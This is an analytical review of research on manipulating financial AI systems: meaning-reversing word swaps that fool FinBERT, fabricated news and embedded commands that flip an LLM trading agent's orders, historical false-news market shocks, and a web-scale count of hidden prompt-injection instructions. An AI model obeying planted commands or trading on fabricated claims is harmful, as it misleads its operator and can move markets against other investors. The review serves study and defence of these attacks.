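Word swaps in reviews change a classifier's label without changing the meaning. Cioboata and Bildea (2026) tested for the opposite failure in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* by reversing a sentence's meaning and checking whether FinBERT's label changed.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 317 sentences that named a company and gave a figure for its performance. It then replaced the key financial term in each with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss" or "revenue" with "cost", and left the company names and numbers unchanged. FinBERT kept its original label for 288 of the 317 sentences, or 90.85%. For example, it rated a rise in an oil company's operating profit as positive, and gave the same rating when "profit" was changed to "cost". It also rated both a fall in earnings and a fall in losses as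 negative.

FinBERT sometimes detected the change. It switched its label from positive to negative when "operating profit grew" became "operating loss grew" in a sentence about the design company Marimekko. The paper says that positive sentences were the most vulnerable, but its figures show the reverse, with FinBERT keeping its label for 94% of negative sentences and 90% of positive ones.

Cioboata and Bildea suggest that FinBERT relies on verbs such as "rose" and "dropped", and on nearby numbers, without accounting for what rose or dropped. The examples fit this explanation, but they did not measure how much each word affected the model's output. The 90.85% figure depends on every swap being a true reversal, and they report no check of this by human readers. "Revenue" and "cost" are not exact opposites, since a growing company's costs often rise with its sales. The result may not hold for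 other models, because FinBERT was the only sentiment model tested.

The obvious drawback of using this method as an attack is that a headline reporting a loss instead of a profit misleads people as well as software, and anyone who checks the accounts will see that it is false. The classifier's weakness may matter more when the bad news is true. If a company's costs have risen, an ordinary sentence saying so could get a positive score, whether or not anyone intended it.

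### What text normalisation can remove

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before it reaches a model. It works best on look-alike letters, because computers store the Latin and Cyrillic versions as different characters. The standard Unicode procedures merge some variants of a letter but don't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so a normalisation program needs its own table of look-alikes. Rizvani and colleagues wrote one that reversed all their letter swaps in less than a tenth of a second per headline.

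That test was easy because the table listed the same swaps they had made. An attacker could use other characters, such as a vertical bar in place of a lower-case L. Changing every bar back to an L would damage genuine headlines that use bars as dividers. Flagging words that mix alphabets would catch many swaps, but not all. Every letter in Exxon Mobil's ticker symbol, XOM, has a Cyrillic lookalike, so an attacker could replace the whole symbol without mixing alphabets.

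Hidden text can in principle be removed, but common tools often leave it in. Three of the four web-scraping libraries that Rizvani and colleagues tested kept it by default. A filter designed to catch one hiding method can miss others, such as zero-size type or text almost the same colour as the background. The researchers recommend that news providers store both the raw headline and a picture of how it appears on screen, so that someone can compare them later. They cite recent work that found that using software to read the words back from the picture is also unreliable.

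Normalisation doesn't stop synonym swaps, because every character is ordinary and visible. It doesn't stop trigger phrases either, although a separate check for improbable strings of words might catch the nonsensical ones. To counter altered quote tweets, a system could discard near-copies of posts it already has. That would probably block the attack Xie and colleagues tested, but the system would then ignore how widely people are repeating a message.

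When a small edit reverses a sentence's meaning, there is nothing in the text to clean, so the classifier itself has to improve. Cioboata and Bildea propose training on pairs of sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. But even a classifier that understood every sentence could accept a completely fabricated story.

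## Fabricated news given to AI trading agents

A false report of a chief executive's arrest can mislead a trading agent without odd spelling or hidden text. The agent interprets the report correctly, and selling would be sensible if it were true. Wang and Saxena measured how often such reports change an agent's trades across about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, and compared their effect with that of commands placed in the same news feed.

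### The agent and the attacker

The agent's prompt gives GPT-4o-mini a stock's recent prices and trading volume, the news, a set of technical indicators, and the agent's cash and holdings. It tells the model to follow the trend, leaning towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages and towards selling when it is below both. The agent can own only one stock at a time.

The attacker can only post text on public channels that the agent's software collects, such as X, Reddit or a fake press-release service. They don't know the prompt or the model, have no money to trade with, and can't break into an established news outlet. Rizvani and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who could alter every headline about a company for a day. In this experiment, the researchers skipped the collection step and put each false item straight into the agent's news, so the success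 rates apply only to posts that have already reached the agent.

The study counts an attack as successful if it changes the action or the number of shares in any way. The main success rates are averages over all texts and stocks.

The decision never changed in the 150 control runs, which rules out random variation. But as the paper acknowledges, these runs can't rule out an effect from adding any text at all. That effect can be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted articles in the news that language models read before forecasting events. For one forecaster, adding five deliberately balanced articles per question raised 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%.

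Wang and Saxena did not test a harmless extra headline. In their closest test, the false news named a different company and changed the decision only 7% of the time, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain much of the main result.

### Techniques and events

The study sorts fabricated evidence by technique and by the event it describes. The five techniques are a single false fact, a vague claim that sentiment has turned, a selective list of evidence, a fake panel of technical indicators, and one conclusion attributed to several sources. The researchers wrote five texts for each technique and ran each text 10 times on every stock, for 3,750 runs. They tested four kinds of command the same way, for another 3,000 runs.

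For the events, they ran 22 texts three times on each stock. Success was highest for regulatory and legal news (67%) and for news about governance and insider trading (64%). It was lowest for general talk about a stock's prospects (26%), with mergers and other corporate actions, unusual market activity, economic data, and earnings in between. When such general talk changed a decision, the new action matched the attacker's aim only 52% of the time, compared with 97% for governance news.

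The paper concludes that the type of event predicts success better than the technique does. The evidence is thin, because not every technique was tested with every event, and each set of tests had its own texts and trading day. The event categories are also only a rough guide to success. A rumour of export controls worked 87% of the time and news of an SEC investigation 29%, though both count as regulatory.

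### False news against commands

| Planted text | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Single false fact | 79.1% |
| Fake indicator panel | 64.8% |
| Several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| Claimed change in sentiment | 50.7% |
| All fabricated evidence | 61.7% |
| Command claiming authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Command to change its instructions | 16.9% |
| Command to bypass its trading rules | 8.9% |
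| Command to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| All embedded instructions | 13.8% |

Fabricated evidence succeeded 4.5 times as often as embedded instructions. Without the tool commands, which this agent couldn't carry out, instructions have an average success rate of 16.2% and the ratio falls to 3.8. The fabricated-evidence category also includes commands, since its selected-evidence texts tell the agent to decide on the listed evidence alone. Without those texts, the average for fabricated evidence is 64%.

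Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's job. Its prompt gives it a fixed goal, a list of inputs to weigh, and a set format for its order. A command to ignore those instructions conflicts with the prompt and gives the agent no reason to think the stock will rise or fall, whereas a false report of an arrest fits the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, for example by giving the same commands to an agent with a looser goal. Resistance also varied by stock. The commands changed more than half of decisions on Amazon and the cloud company Nebius, but none on Apple, Lumentum, Micron or SanDisk. If a fixed goal were enough to protect the agent, the choice of stock shouldn't matter so much. Perhaps some decisions were so close that almost any text could change them.

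The way the researchers planted the texts may also have favoured news over commands. In the main test, they added each false item at the end of the news under a label marking it as adversarial, and they seem to have done the same with the commands. When they later placed the 12 strongest news items first, as ordinary headlines, success against the same model rose from 34% to 60%. They did not try this with the commands, so 16% may understate how often an unlabelled command would succeed.

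A second trading experiment found no advantage for false news over embedded instructions. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents built on GPT-4.1 by altering a tenth of the incoming items. Fabricated news steered 19% to 22% of the decisions it could have changed, and embedded instructions steered 24% to 30%. The difference could be due to chance.

Na and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the final decision matched the attacker's target. They also put the commands in social-media posts, which an analyst agent summarised for the other agents. An agent with that job has no trading rule for a command to contradict, which is consistent with Wang and Saxena's explanation. The large gap Wang and Saxena found may be specific to a single agent that both reads the news and places the order.

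### Two claims that never failed

Two of the false facts changed the decision in all 10 runs on all 15 stocks. In one, police had arrested the company's chief executive overnight, and in the other, its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Each was about 30 words long. The original texts referred to "this company", but the result was the same when the researchers used the stock's ticker symbol instead, as a real post would.

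Repeated runs on one stock are nearly identical, so the researchers treat the evidence as 15 successes out of 15 rather than 150 out of 150. The 95% confidence interval for the share of stocks on which such a claim works runs from 78% to 100%. The lower end is the value of *p* that solves *p*¹⁵ = 0.025, which means a claim that worked on only 78% of stocks would still succeed on 15 in a row about one time in 40. The interval is calculated as if the stocks were a random sample, but the researchers chose them, and most are technology companies.

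The agent owned no shares in these tests, and its prompt describes selling only as a way to close a position. It had planned to do nothing on 10 of the 15 stocks, so for those the false news of an arrest presumably led it to order a sale of shares it didn't have. In an account that allows short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), that order opens a bet against the company. In an ordinary account the order would probably fail, and no trade would take place. The result matters more for the other five stocks, which the agent had been about to buy before the false news stopped it.

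### Removing a credibility cue

To find out what made the texts effective, Wang and Saxena took five of the most successful ones and changed one feature at a time. In the arrest story, removing either the named source or the signs of urgency, such as "breaking" and "this morning", cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Describing the news as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80% across the texts, while length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface markers of credibility, and that a filter that removed those markers would also keep it from recognizing real breaking news.

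This is the study's most striking result, but it rests on very little data. The researchers tried each text on a single stock, with five runs per version, so the fall from 100% to 0% means five successes became none. They also used a low randomness setting, which makes the five runs nearly repeats of one observation.

The edits also removed information that a careful trader would care about. One of the phrases counted as a source was "trading halt", which means that the exchange has stopped trading in the stock and would be news in itself if true. Without "this morning", the arrest could have happened today or last year. The result shows that small changes in wording can decide whether this agent acts, but some of those changes may have given it good reason not to.

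Lu and Zhang found that the supposed source of fabricated articles made no difference to their effect on forecasts. Five articles raised the average forecast probability by about 21 percentage points, whether the same articles were labelled as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites, or the outlets most common in the collection. Wang and Saxena take the contrast to mean that the named source influences trading agents but not forecasters.

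The two tests changed different things, though. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher label on a full-length news article, while Wang and Saxena cut words from a claim of about 30 words. Models may ignore a label and still respond to cues in the text. The forecasters also ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may use source labels less than larger models do.

### About to hold or about to buy

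Without any attack, the agent would have bought five of the stocks and held off on the other ten. Fabricated evidence succeeded 68% of the time on those ten and 48% on the five. The difference was largest for the fake indicator panels, which succeeded 91% of the time on the ten and 12% on the five. The single false facts succeeded more often on the five (100%) than on the ten (69%).

The paper's explanation is that a fake panel can lead an agent to trade when it had planned no trade, but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support. A simpler explanation is that the panels were good news. The paper describes them as written to look like signs of a rising price, and an agent that was going to buy anyway will usually still buy after reading one. That counts as a failed attack because the decision didn't change. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent about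 to buy can resist a fake panel predicting a fall.

The same problem affects the comparison of good and bad news. Reports of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and reports of weak earnings changed 22%, and good news changed decisions more often in every matched pair. The agent owned nothing and mostly planned not to trade, so good news could prompt a purchase, while bad news often confirmed the existing plan.

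Attacks also succeeded less often when the agent was told to be cautious. In a test on five stocks, the average success rate was 70% when the agent was told to trade aggressively and 28% when it was told to trade only when very confident. All of the reduction came from the three stocks the cautious agent planned to leave alone, where no attack succeeded. On the two it planned to buy, it still changed its decision 70% of the time.

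Attacks never succeeded when the agent already owned the stock, because in those tests it had already decided to sell whether it was making or losing money, so bad news could not change its decision. Few real trend-followers sell everything they own at the next opportunity, so these tests don't show how a more typical agent would react to fake news about a stock it holds. A separate experiment in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) partly fills this gap. It gave three newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position to manage, and each sold all of it after one fake headline.

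### One false headline among 240

A real news feed contains many other stories, which might weaken the effect of a false one. To test this, the researchers placed a false claim among 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines and ran each size five times for each of three stocks. The false claim changed the agent's decision in all 60 runs.

The extra headlines were weak competition for the false claim. The researchers drew them from a pool of 12, so the longest feed repeated each one about 20 times, and they covered the general economy instead of the company. The experiment shows that adding such headlines doesn't weaken the effect of a claim that is the only news about the stock. If a rumour of an arrest spread in a real market, the company might deny it, and reporters would call the police. Wang and Saxena didn't include genuine reports contradicting the false claim, and they name doing so as the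 stronger test still to run.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old and inexpensive model by late 2026. The paper argues that the choice is realistic because someone trading on news needs fast, cheap decisions. Newer models resisted some of the attacks, but none resisted all of them. All the trading was simulated on past prices. The agent typically used about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power to trade in the direction the attacker chose.

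### Why AutoRedTrader's rate is lower

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that alters genuine Bitcoin news, for example by reversing a trend, changing a figure or giving an event a different cause. The program keeps only fakes that resemble the original and get past a misinformation detector. It then records which kinds of change affected the trading agent's decisions and uses those kinds more often.

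Over 60 days in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%). The best rival method changed 13, so the paper's reported advantage is three decisions. The paper doesn't report how often the agent's decisions differ between two runs without the attack, so some of the 16 changes may be random variation.

Several differences help explain why this rate is so far below 62%. When the agent searched its collection, 69% of the items it retrieved were fake, so it still saw some genuine news. A slightly altered figure also gives less reason to trade than an arrest does. Bitcoin has no chief executive, so the fakes could not report one's arrest, the kind of claim that worked best on shares.

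The agent's training data may have been another source of information. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can recall past market prices, and that trading agents do much worse on dates after their training data ends. If the model in the Bitcoin test was trained on prices from 2023, it may have been able to roughly predict what came next, regardless of the altered news.

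AutoRedTrader's attacker could also rewrite part of the agent's prompt, for example to make the agent overconfident or afraid of losses, which nobody can do with a public post. Without this step, the attack changed 14 decisions instead of 16, so most of its effect came from the news.

Giving the agent a summary of recent price patterns cut the number of changed decisions to 11. This is some evidence that market data can counter false news, at least when the two conflict. The summary would help less against a false report of an overnight arrest, since prices may not have had time to react.

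### What TradeTrap measures

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) report returns rather than changed decisions, so their results can't be compared with either percentage. They gave agents $5,000 to trade about 100 large American stocks over one simulated month. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news, and 5.26% when invented crises and breakthroughs replaced some of the real stories. The agent therefore did worse with the altered news than with no news. The test covered only one month, apparently with one run per condition, so a few lucky trades could account for much of the difference.

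A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with the false news. The paper calls this close to the agent's normal performance and suggests that the fixed steps protected it. But in the other experiments, the same type of agent earned just under 1% when it wasn't attacked, and the paper reports no run in which it received genuine news. These results therefore can't show how much the false news affected the agent.

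TradeTrap's other attacks require access to the operator's own system, for example to change the agent's prompt or its record of what it owns. One of them shows why profit is a poor measure of manipulation. When a false record showed that the first agent held none of a certain stock, the agent kept buying more, and its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83%. Similarly, AutoRedTrader's own attack lowered the Bitcoin agent's return only from 23.50% to 22.27%, and the three rival attacks raised it, one of them to 52.73%.

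## Whether one false post can move a market

The trading agents described so far traded at past prices, which their orders couldn't change. In a real market, a false report that enough traders act on will move the price, and that affects people who never saw the report. This happened in 2013 and 2025, before ordinary investors could easily hand their accounts to an AI agent. Wang and Saxena note that Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their brokerage accounts in 2026, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed.

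### The White House tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives the times of the posts to the second. The levels of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, come from *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013), a Bloomberg report published that afternoon.

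| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07:50 pm | The false tweet appears, with the S&P 500 at about 1,578 |
| By 1:10 pm | The index falls to 1,563.03 |
| 1:10:02 pm | An Associated Press writer tweets that hackers have taken over the account |
| 1:10:06 pm | A correspondent in the White House basement tweets that the account seems hacked |
| About 1:13 pm | The index has recovered |

The $136 billion figure is the 0.93% fall multiplied by the value of the whole index, about $14.6 trillion, according to International Business Times, which credits Reuters. Nobody had to sell $136 billion of shares to cause the fall, because the latest trades set the price of every share, including the great majority that did not change hands. Most shareholders had lost nothing by 1:13, but those who sold near the bottom lost money, perhaps including investors with stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale automatically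 once a price falls to a set level.

The selling was fairly selective. Of the 2,113 securities in Toronto whose price changes Baldauf and Mollner could classify, 489 fell, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move. Mining shares tended to rise and bank shares tended to fall, much as they might have after a real attack.

### Did people or programs sell first?

Trading firms had software that could read the tweet. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reports that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were already selling news in a form that trading programs could score for sentiment, and that a company called Streambase had let clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009. One programmer told The Wall Street Journal (2013) that the kind of program probably involved would have taken any computer science major less than a day to build.

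It is much less clear whether such programs started the selling. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, so he thought people had made the first trades and programs that follow prices had then joined in. Rick Fier, a trading director quoted by Bloomberg, thought programs had started it, saying that "No human believed the story."

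A delay of 15 seconds doesn't show whether people or programs started the fall. A person could read a tweet and sell in that time, but a program might also take that long if it received tweets late or waited for others to repeat them. R&D World, reporting on an academic study of the episode, says nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. Programs very probably made it faster, but the evidence that they started it is weak.

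People have also blamed software for other errors because they thought no person would have been fooled. A false headline briefly lifted Apple's shares to about $158 before they fell back to around $155. The Benton Institute's *Why fake news is a problem for Wall Street* relayed a suggestion that bots must have traded on the headline, because it was too absurd to fool people. That is a guess about who traded, and a person who expects bots to buy also has a reason to buy.

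### The tariff rumour of 2025

The second episode involved far more money and a longer chain of people. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), an NPR report, traces it to a Fox News interview at 8:30 am on 7 April 2025. The interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider pausing his new tariffs for 90 days, and Hassett said the president would decide.

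Around 10:11, an X account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,100 followers, posted that Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by 10:12. About a minute later, the claim appeared on Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The White House then denied it.

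According to The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market*, the S&P 500 rose nearly 6% in ten minutes, adding $2.4 trillion, and lost over $2.2 trillion of that by 10:40. Fortune (2025) puts the rise at over 7%, probably because it measured from a lower starting point.

The $2.4 trillion figure covers 10:08 to 10:18, which starts three minutes before the first traced post. Prices may already have been rising for another reason, or the rumour may have reached traders by another route. According to Michigan Public, whoever runs Hammer Capital claimed the information came from "trading desks" but would not elaborate. If that is true, the post partly reported what traders already believed.

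The rally also helped spread the claim behind it, because journalists went looking for a reason prices were rising. CNBC told NBC News that it aired the unconfirmed headline while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". That coverage gave people another reason to buy. This could happen without software that reads news, and the published timelines don't show how much of the buying came from programs.

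The Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) says the rumour's origin was unclear but that it appeared to be a misreading of Hassett's interview, so it does not look like a planned attack either.

### Many agents and few models

After the 2013 tweet, Hunsader complained to Gandel that "the diversity of traders in the market is gone". Wang and Saxena make a similar argument about AI agents. When people disagree about a report, some sell and others buy, so the price may not move far. If thousands of agents run on a few similar models and read the same feeds, a false headline could lead most of them to make the same trade at once, leaving few traders to take the other side.

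In their survey, Franklin and colleagues call attacks on groups of agents "systemic traps". In a congestion trap, a signal makes many similar agents do the same thing at once. One of the survey's examples is a headline that sets off a sell-off among financial agents. In an interdependence cascade, the agents react to one another. A fabricated financial report leads a few to sell, the price drops, and other agents treat the drop as news and sell too.

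A cascade has a threshold. Suppose that every dollar of selling triggers a further *r* dollars of selling by agents watching the price. Total selling per original dollar is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

which is $2 when *r* is 0.5 and $10 when *r* is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. The same agents can therefore absorb one shock and amplify another, depending on how strongly they respond to each other. The survey's historical example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, which began with a large automated sell order and involved no false text.

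The other systemic traps use different kinds of coordination. A planted signal could help rival pricing programs keep their prices high. An attacker could split a command into harmless-looking pieces that a team of agents reassembles. One person could also pose as many independent agents.

Neither the survey nor Wang and Saxena's paper gives a live example of AI agents moving a price because of a false text. Wang and Saxena cite the 2013 tweet as an example of a real disruption. Matija Franklin, the survey's lead author, wrote on X that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The survey describes systemic traps as more theoretical than most of the others. The two claims can both be true, since a laboratory demonstration is far short of a market crash.

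The paper's best evidence for similar behaviour is that the same 12 false news items changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. But these averages don't show that the same headlines swayed each model, or that the models' owners would have been trading the same stocks. The paper also says that developers keep profitable agents private. If so, outsiders can't know how alike those agents are.

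Agents built on the same model can also react quite differently. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed negative posts about Apple to several trading systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, over one simulated month. When 15% of the posts a system read were false, a single agent's return fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the return of a team with separate analysts fell by 0.6. At 75%, the drops were 5.4 and 4.4 points. The team's design seems to have protected it against a small share of false posts but not a large one.

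### What 10,000 agents would buy

If one post led 10,000 agents like Wang and Saxena's to place $16,000 of orders each, the orders would total $160 million. The daily trading figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| | Large stock | Thinly traded stock |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed trading per day | $10 billion | $5 million |
| $160 million as a share of it | 1.6% | 3,200% |
| Average trading per minute | $25.6 million | $12,800 |
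| Agents needed to place a tenth of a day's trading | 62,500 | 31 |

For the large stock, $160 million is about six minutes of ordinary trading. It would be hard to notice if spread over a day, but if it all arrived within ten seconds, it would be about 37 times the normal flow. In the thinly traded stock, one agent's order is larger than an average minute's trading, and 10,000 agents could fill only a small fraction of their orders near the current price. A small company therefore looks like a more likely victim than the S&P 500, although fewer agents probably follow it.

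To get from orders to prices, Wang and Saxena use a standard approximation in which the price change is proportional to net buying:

price change = *λ* × *Q*

The paper puts *λ* at roughly 10⁻⁷ for a thinly traded stock. Its units are unclear, but its results make sense if each dollar of net buying (*Q*) raises the price by one ten-millionth. A $16,000 order then raises the price by 0.16%. On average, the agent pays about half of that increase, or $13 on the whole order, which is within the paper's estimate of $5 to $20 per attack.

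The paper scales this up to about $10 for each agent, as if each one traded alone, but the worry is that they trade together. If 100 agents buy at once, *Q* is $1.6 million, the price rises 16%, and each agent overpays by about $1,280, a hundred times as much as it would alone. The total cost grows with the square of the number of agents. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that costs rise faster than the number of agents when orders cluster, but they don't calculate by how much.

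This formula can't hold for large numbers of agents. For 10,000 agents it implies a price rise of 1,600%, and well before then other shareholders would sell or the exchange would step in. By the same arithmetic, about 63 agents would move the price by 10%. At the time of the 2013 tweet, exchanges paused trading in most American stocks for five minutes if the price fell 10% within five minutes, and they were introducing limits on moves in either direction. The tweet triggered none of these pauses, because large companies such as Apple and Exxon Mobil fell only about 1%.

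The $160 million figure also depends on the false post being good news. If the post falsely reported an arrest, agents that own no shares and can't sell short might cancel purchases but would have nothing to sell.

Timing could make the effect smaller or larger. The simulated agent decided once a day, and its order filled at the next market opening. In real life, that delay would often give a company a night to deny the story. But without a denial, everyone's orders would reach the market together at the opening. A false post late in the session could instead distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings.

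### Profit and loss in the simulation

Wang and Saxena also tracked how the attacks affected the agent's account over two months, using six stocks and a starting balance of $10,000. A single false item made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news than without an attack.

Repeated false news had larger effects. A campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average. The median gain was $746, and nearly two-thirds of the combined gain came from one stock, the chipmaker Micron. The campaign also deepened the account's largest drop from a peak by 7.9 percentage points. A campaign of false bad news cost the account $309 on average, mostly by keeping the agent out of shares that rose.

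These results mainly show how the six stocks did in those two months. The agent's orders did not affect prices. The simulation therefore leaves out the most obvious way for the agent's owner to lose money, which is to buy shares after other misled agents have pushed up the price and still hold them when the truth comes out.

Wang and Saxena's attacker has no money to trade with, but a richer one might profit from that loss by buying shares before posting and selling them to the agents. The paper estimates the profit at about $10 per agent, or $100,000 from 10,000 agents. This estimate again treats each agent as trading alone, so it is little help in predicting what an attacker could make from many agents trading at once.

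### Traders who bet against the error

Such errors will probably be brief. If misled agents push a price too high or too low, anyone who knows better can profit by trading against them, which moves the price back. Fier said he bought shares during the 2013 fall. Predictable AI agents should attract more traders like him, and some of those traders could be AI agents that check stories before acting.

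Yet the timing of both reversals suggests that this mechanism depends on someone exposing the story as false. In 2013 the index reached its low at about 1:10, just as journalists exposed the hoax, and in 2025 the rally collapsed after the White House denial. Until then, betting against the story was risky. John Carey, a fund manager quoted by Wang and colleagues at Bloomberg, guessed that a true report would have led to a larger fall. On the exchange floor, Jonathan Corpina phoned a client near the White House, who could see that nothing was happening. A trader may have no such contact to check a report that police arrested the head of a small mining company overnight.

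Fast traders can profit from a false report by withdrawing their offers instead of correcting the price. Baldauf and Mollner found that brokers with faster clients were quicker to withdraw offers to trade at the old prices, leaving slower brokers to fill orders at a loss. The faster brokers returned once prices had moved. Their advantage over slower brokers was small, about 79 Canadian cents a second, and the study could not determine whether the fast clients had read the tweet or merely seen other prices fall.

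### How the law treats a lie told to machines

A false post about a company can be illegal even if only software believed it. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of important facts, and other deceptive conduct, in connection with buying or selling securities. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a price, if the person spreading it knew or should have known that it was false. Although an AI agent is not a legal person, it trades with a person's money, and neither rule requires that a human read the post.

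The author's state of mind matters more. Inventing an arrest to sell shares at a better price is a straightforward case of fraud, but misunderstanding a television interview and posting the mistake in good faith is not, even if the market then moves by trillions. Hidden text is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue about whether a line that people can't see on a web page is a statement to investors at all, though hiding it would itself be evidence of an intent to deceive. Careful wording in an annual report is much safer for its author, as long as the facts are true and the overall impression is not misleading.

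Wang and Saxena point out that regulators already treat manipulation through social media as market manipulation, but it may be hard to detect. Conventional schemes often leave a trail of fake orders or of trades someone makes with themselves. Here the agents' orders are genuine, and the person who caused them may never have traded.

It is less clear who is responsible for what the agent does next. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind survey warns of an "accountability gap" when a manipulated agent commits a financial crime, because the blame could fall on its operator, the company that made the model, or the owner of the website that misled it. Wang and Saxena report that American lawmakers have begun asking the SEC how it will supervise trading by AI agents.

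## Instructions to AI systems hidden in web pages

Website owners who plant instructions for AI systems seem to do so more often to keep those systems away than to defraud anyone. The main evidence is a study by Khodayari and colleagues, the most detailed count so far of instructions embedded in web pages. Before that, researchers had known for years that such instructions could hijack a language model, but they had little idea how many were online, who had written them, or what they were meant to do.

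### Searching 1.2 billion pages

The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies billions of public web pages. This portion contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as shop.example.com). They looked for 3,963 phrases, which they created by substituting other verbs and nouns into known attack wordings. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find servers that no web page links to.

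The search produced 31,206 matches, but matching text often only discusses the attack. Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found that most of its first matches came from research papers, security articles and teaching material. To exclude such text, Khodayari and colleagues grouped matches with the same surrounding text and position, and two reviewers judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a program. They confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, but only 43% of their matches from Common Crawl were confirmed.

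"Confirmed" is slightly too strong, because the team accepted every match in an HTTP header without checking it. Headers contain 7,887 of the instructions, just over half, and the manual checks covered only the rest. It is reasonable to assume that the header matches are real instructions, since people don't publish tutorials in headers.

The count of 15,387 is a minimum, and nobody knows how far below the true figure it is. The keyword search would miss most commands in other languages, in pictures or in unfamiliar phrasing. The archive also lacks most social media, pages behind a login, and text that a server shows to AI agents but not to ordinary crawlers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page designed to get a scam advert for "military glasses" past an AI reviewer. The page contained 24 attempts, with some commands encoded, some split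 up and some written with lookalike letters. A keyword search might find such a page by its plainer commands but miss one that had only the disguised versions.

The same limitation affects the finding that 99% of the instructions order the model to abandon its current task. Many of the search phrases were themselves such orders, so the figure doesn't measure how common gentler persuasion is.

### Why page counts and host counts differ

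The study estimates how common the practice is from Common Crawl alone, where it found instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts, which is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the practice as widespread. The rate was generally even lower among the 10,000 most popular sites.

| Who wrote the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
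|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| People posting jobs, goods and similar listings on a platform | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| People leaving comments or forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

A site operator can put the same instruction on every page by adding one header to the server's settings, so a count of pages can include one person's decision thousands of times. A count of hosts would include a job board only once, even though hundreds of employers may each have written their own advert there.

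Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the total. The number of pages a template appears on can be very different from the number of hosts. One template, which asks for a story on some subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which asks for a fixed piece of text to be repeated endlessly, appears on 1,019 pages and 1,018 hosts. The second looks like a standard server setup that somebody copied many times, although the researchers didn't trace its origin.

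That one template appears on half of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. Most of all the hosts in the data (1,757) came only from Censys and Shodan, which the researchers had searched for exactly these phrases. The combined data can therefore show what people write, but not what share of the web's hosts contain such text.

### Sabotage, protection and theft

The reviewers also labelled what each instruction was for. An instruction could have several labels, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

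| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random numbers or repeated nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not copy this page or train on it |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise or cite this page, product or person |
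| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Some sites use hidden instructions defensively, to detect bots. An employer can use a line in a job advert to ask any AI system to begin the application with a particular phrase, then check applications for that phrase. A few sites set traps that require more work. One trap is an instruction to visit a certain address and submit the program's model name and the answer to a sum, which a simple crawler could not do.

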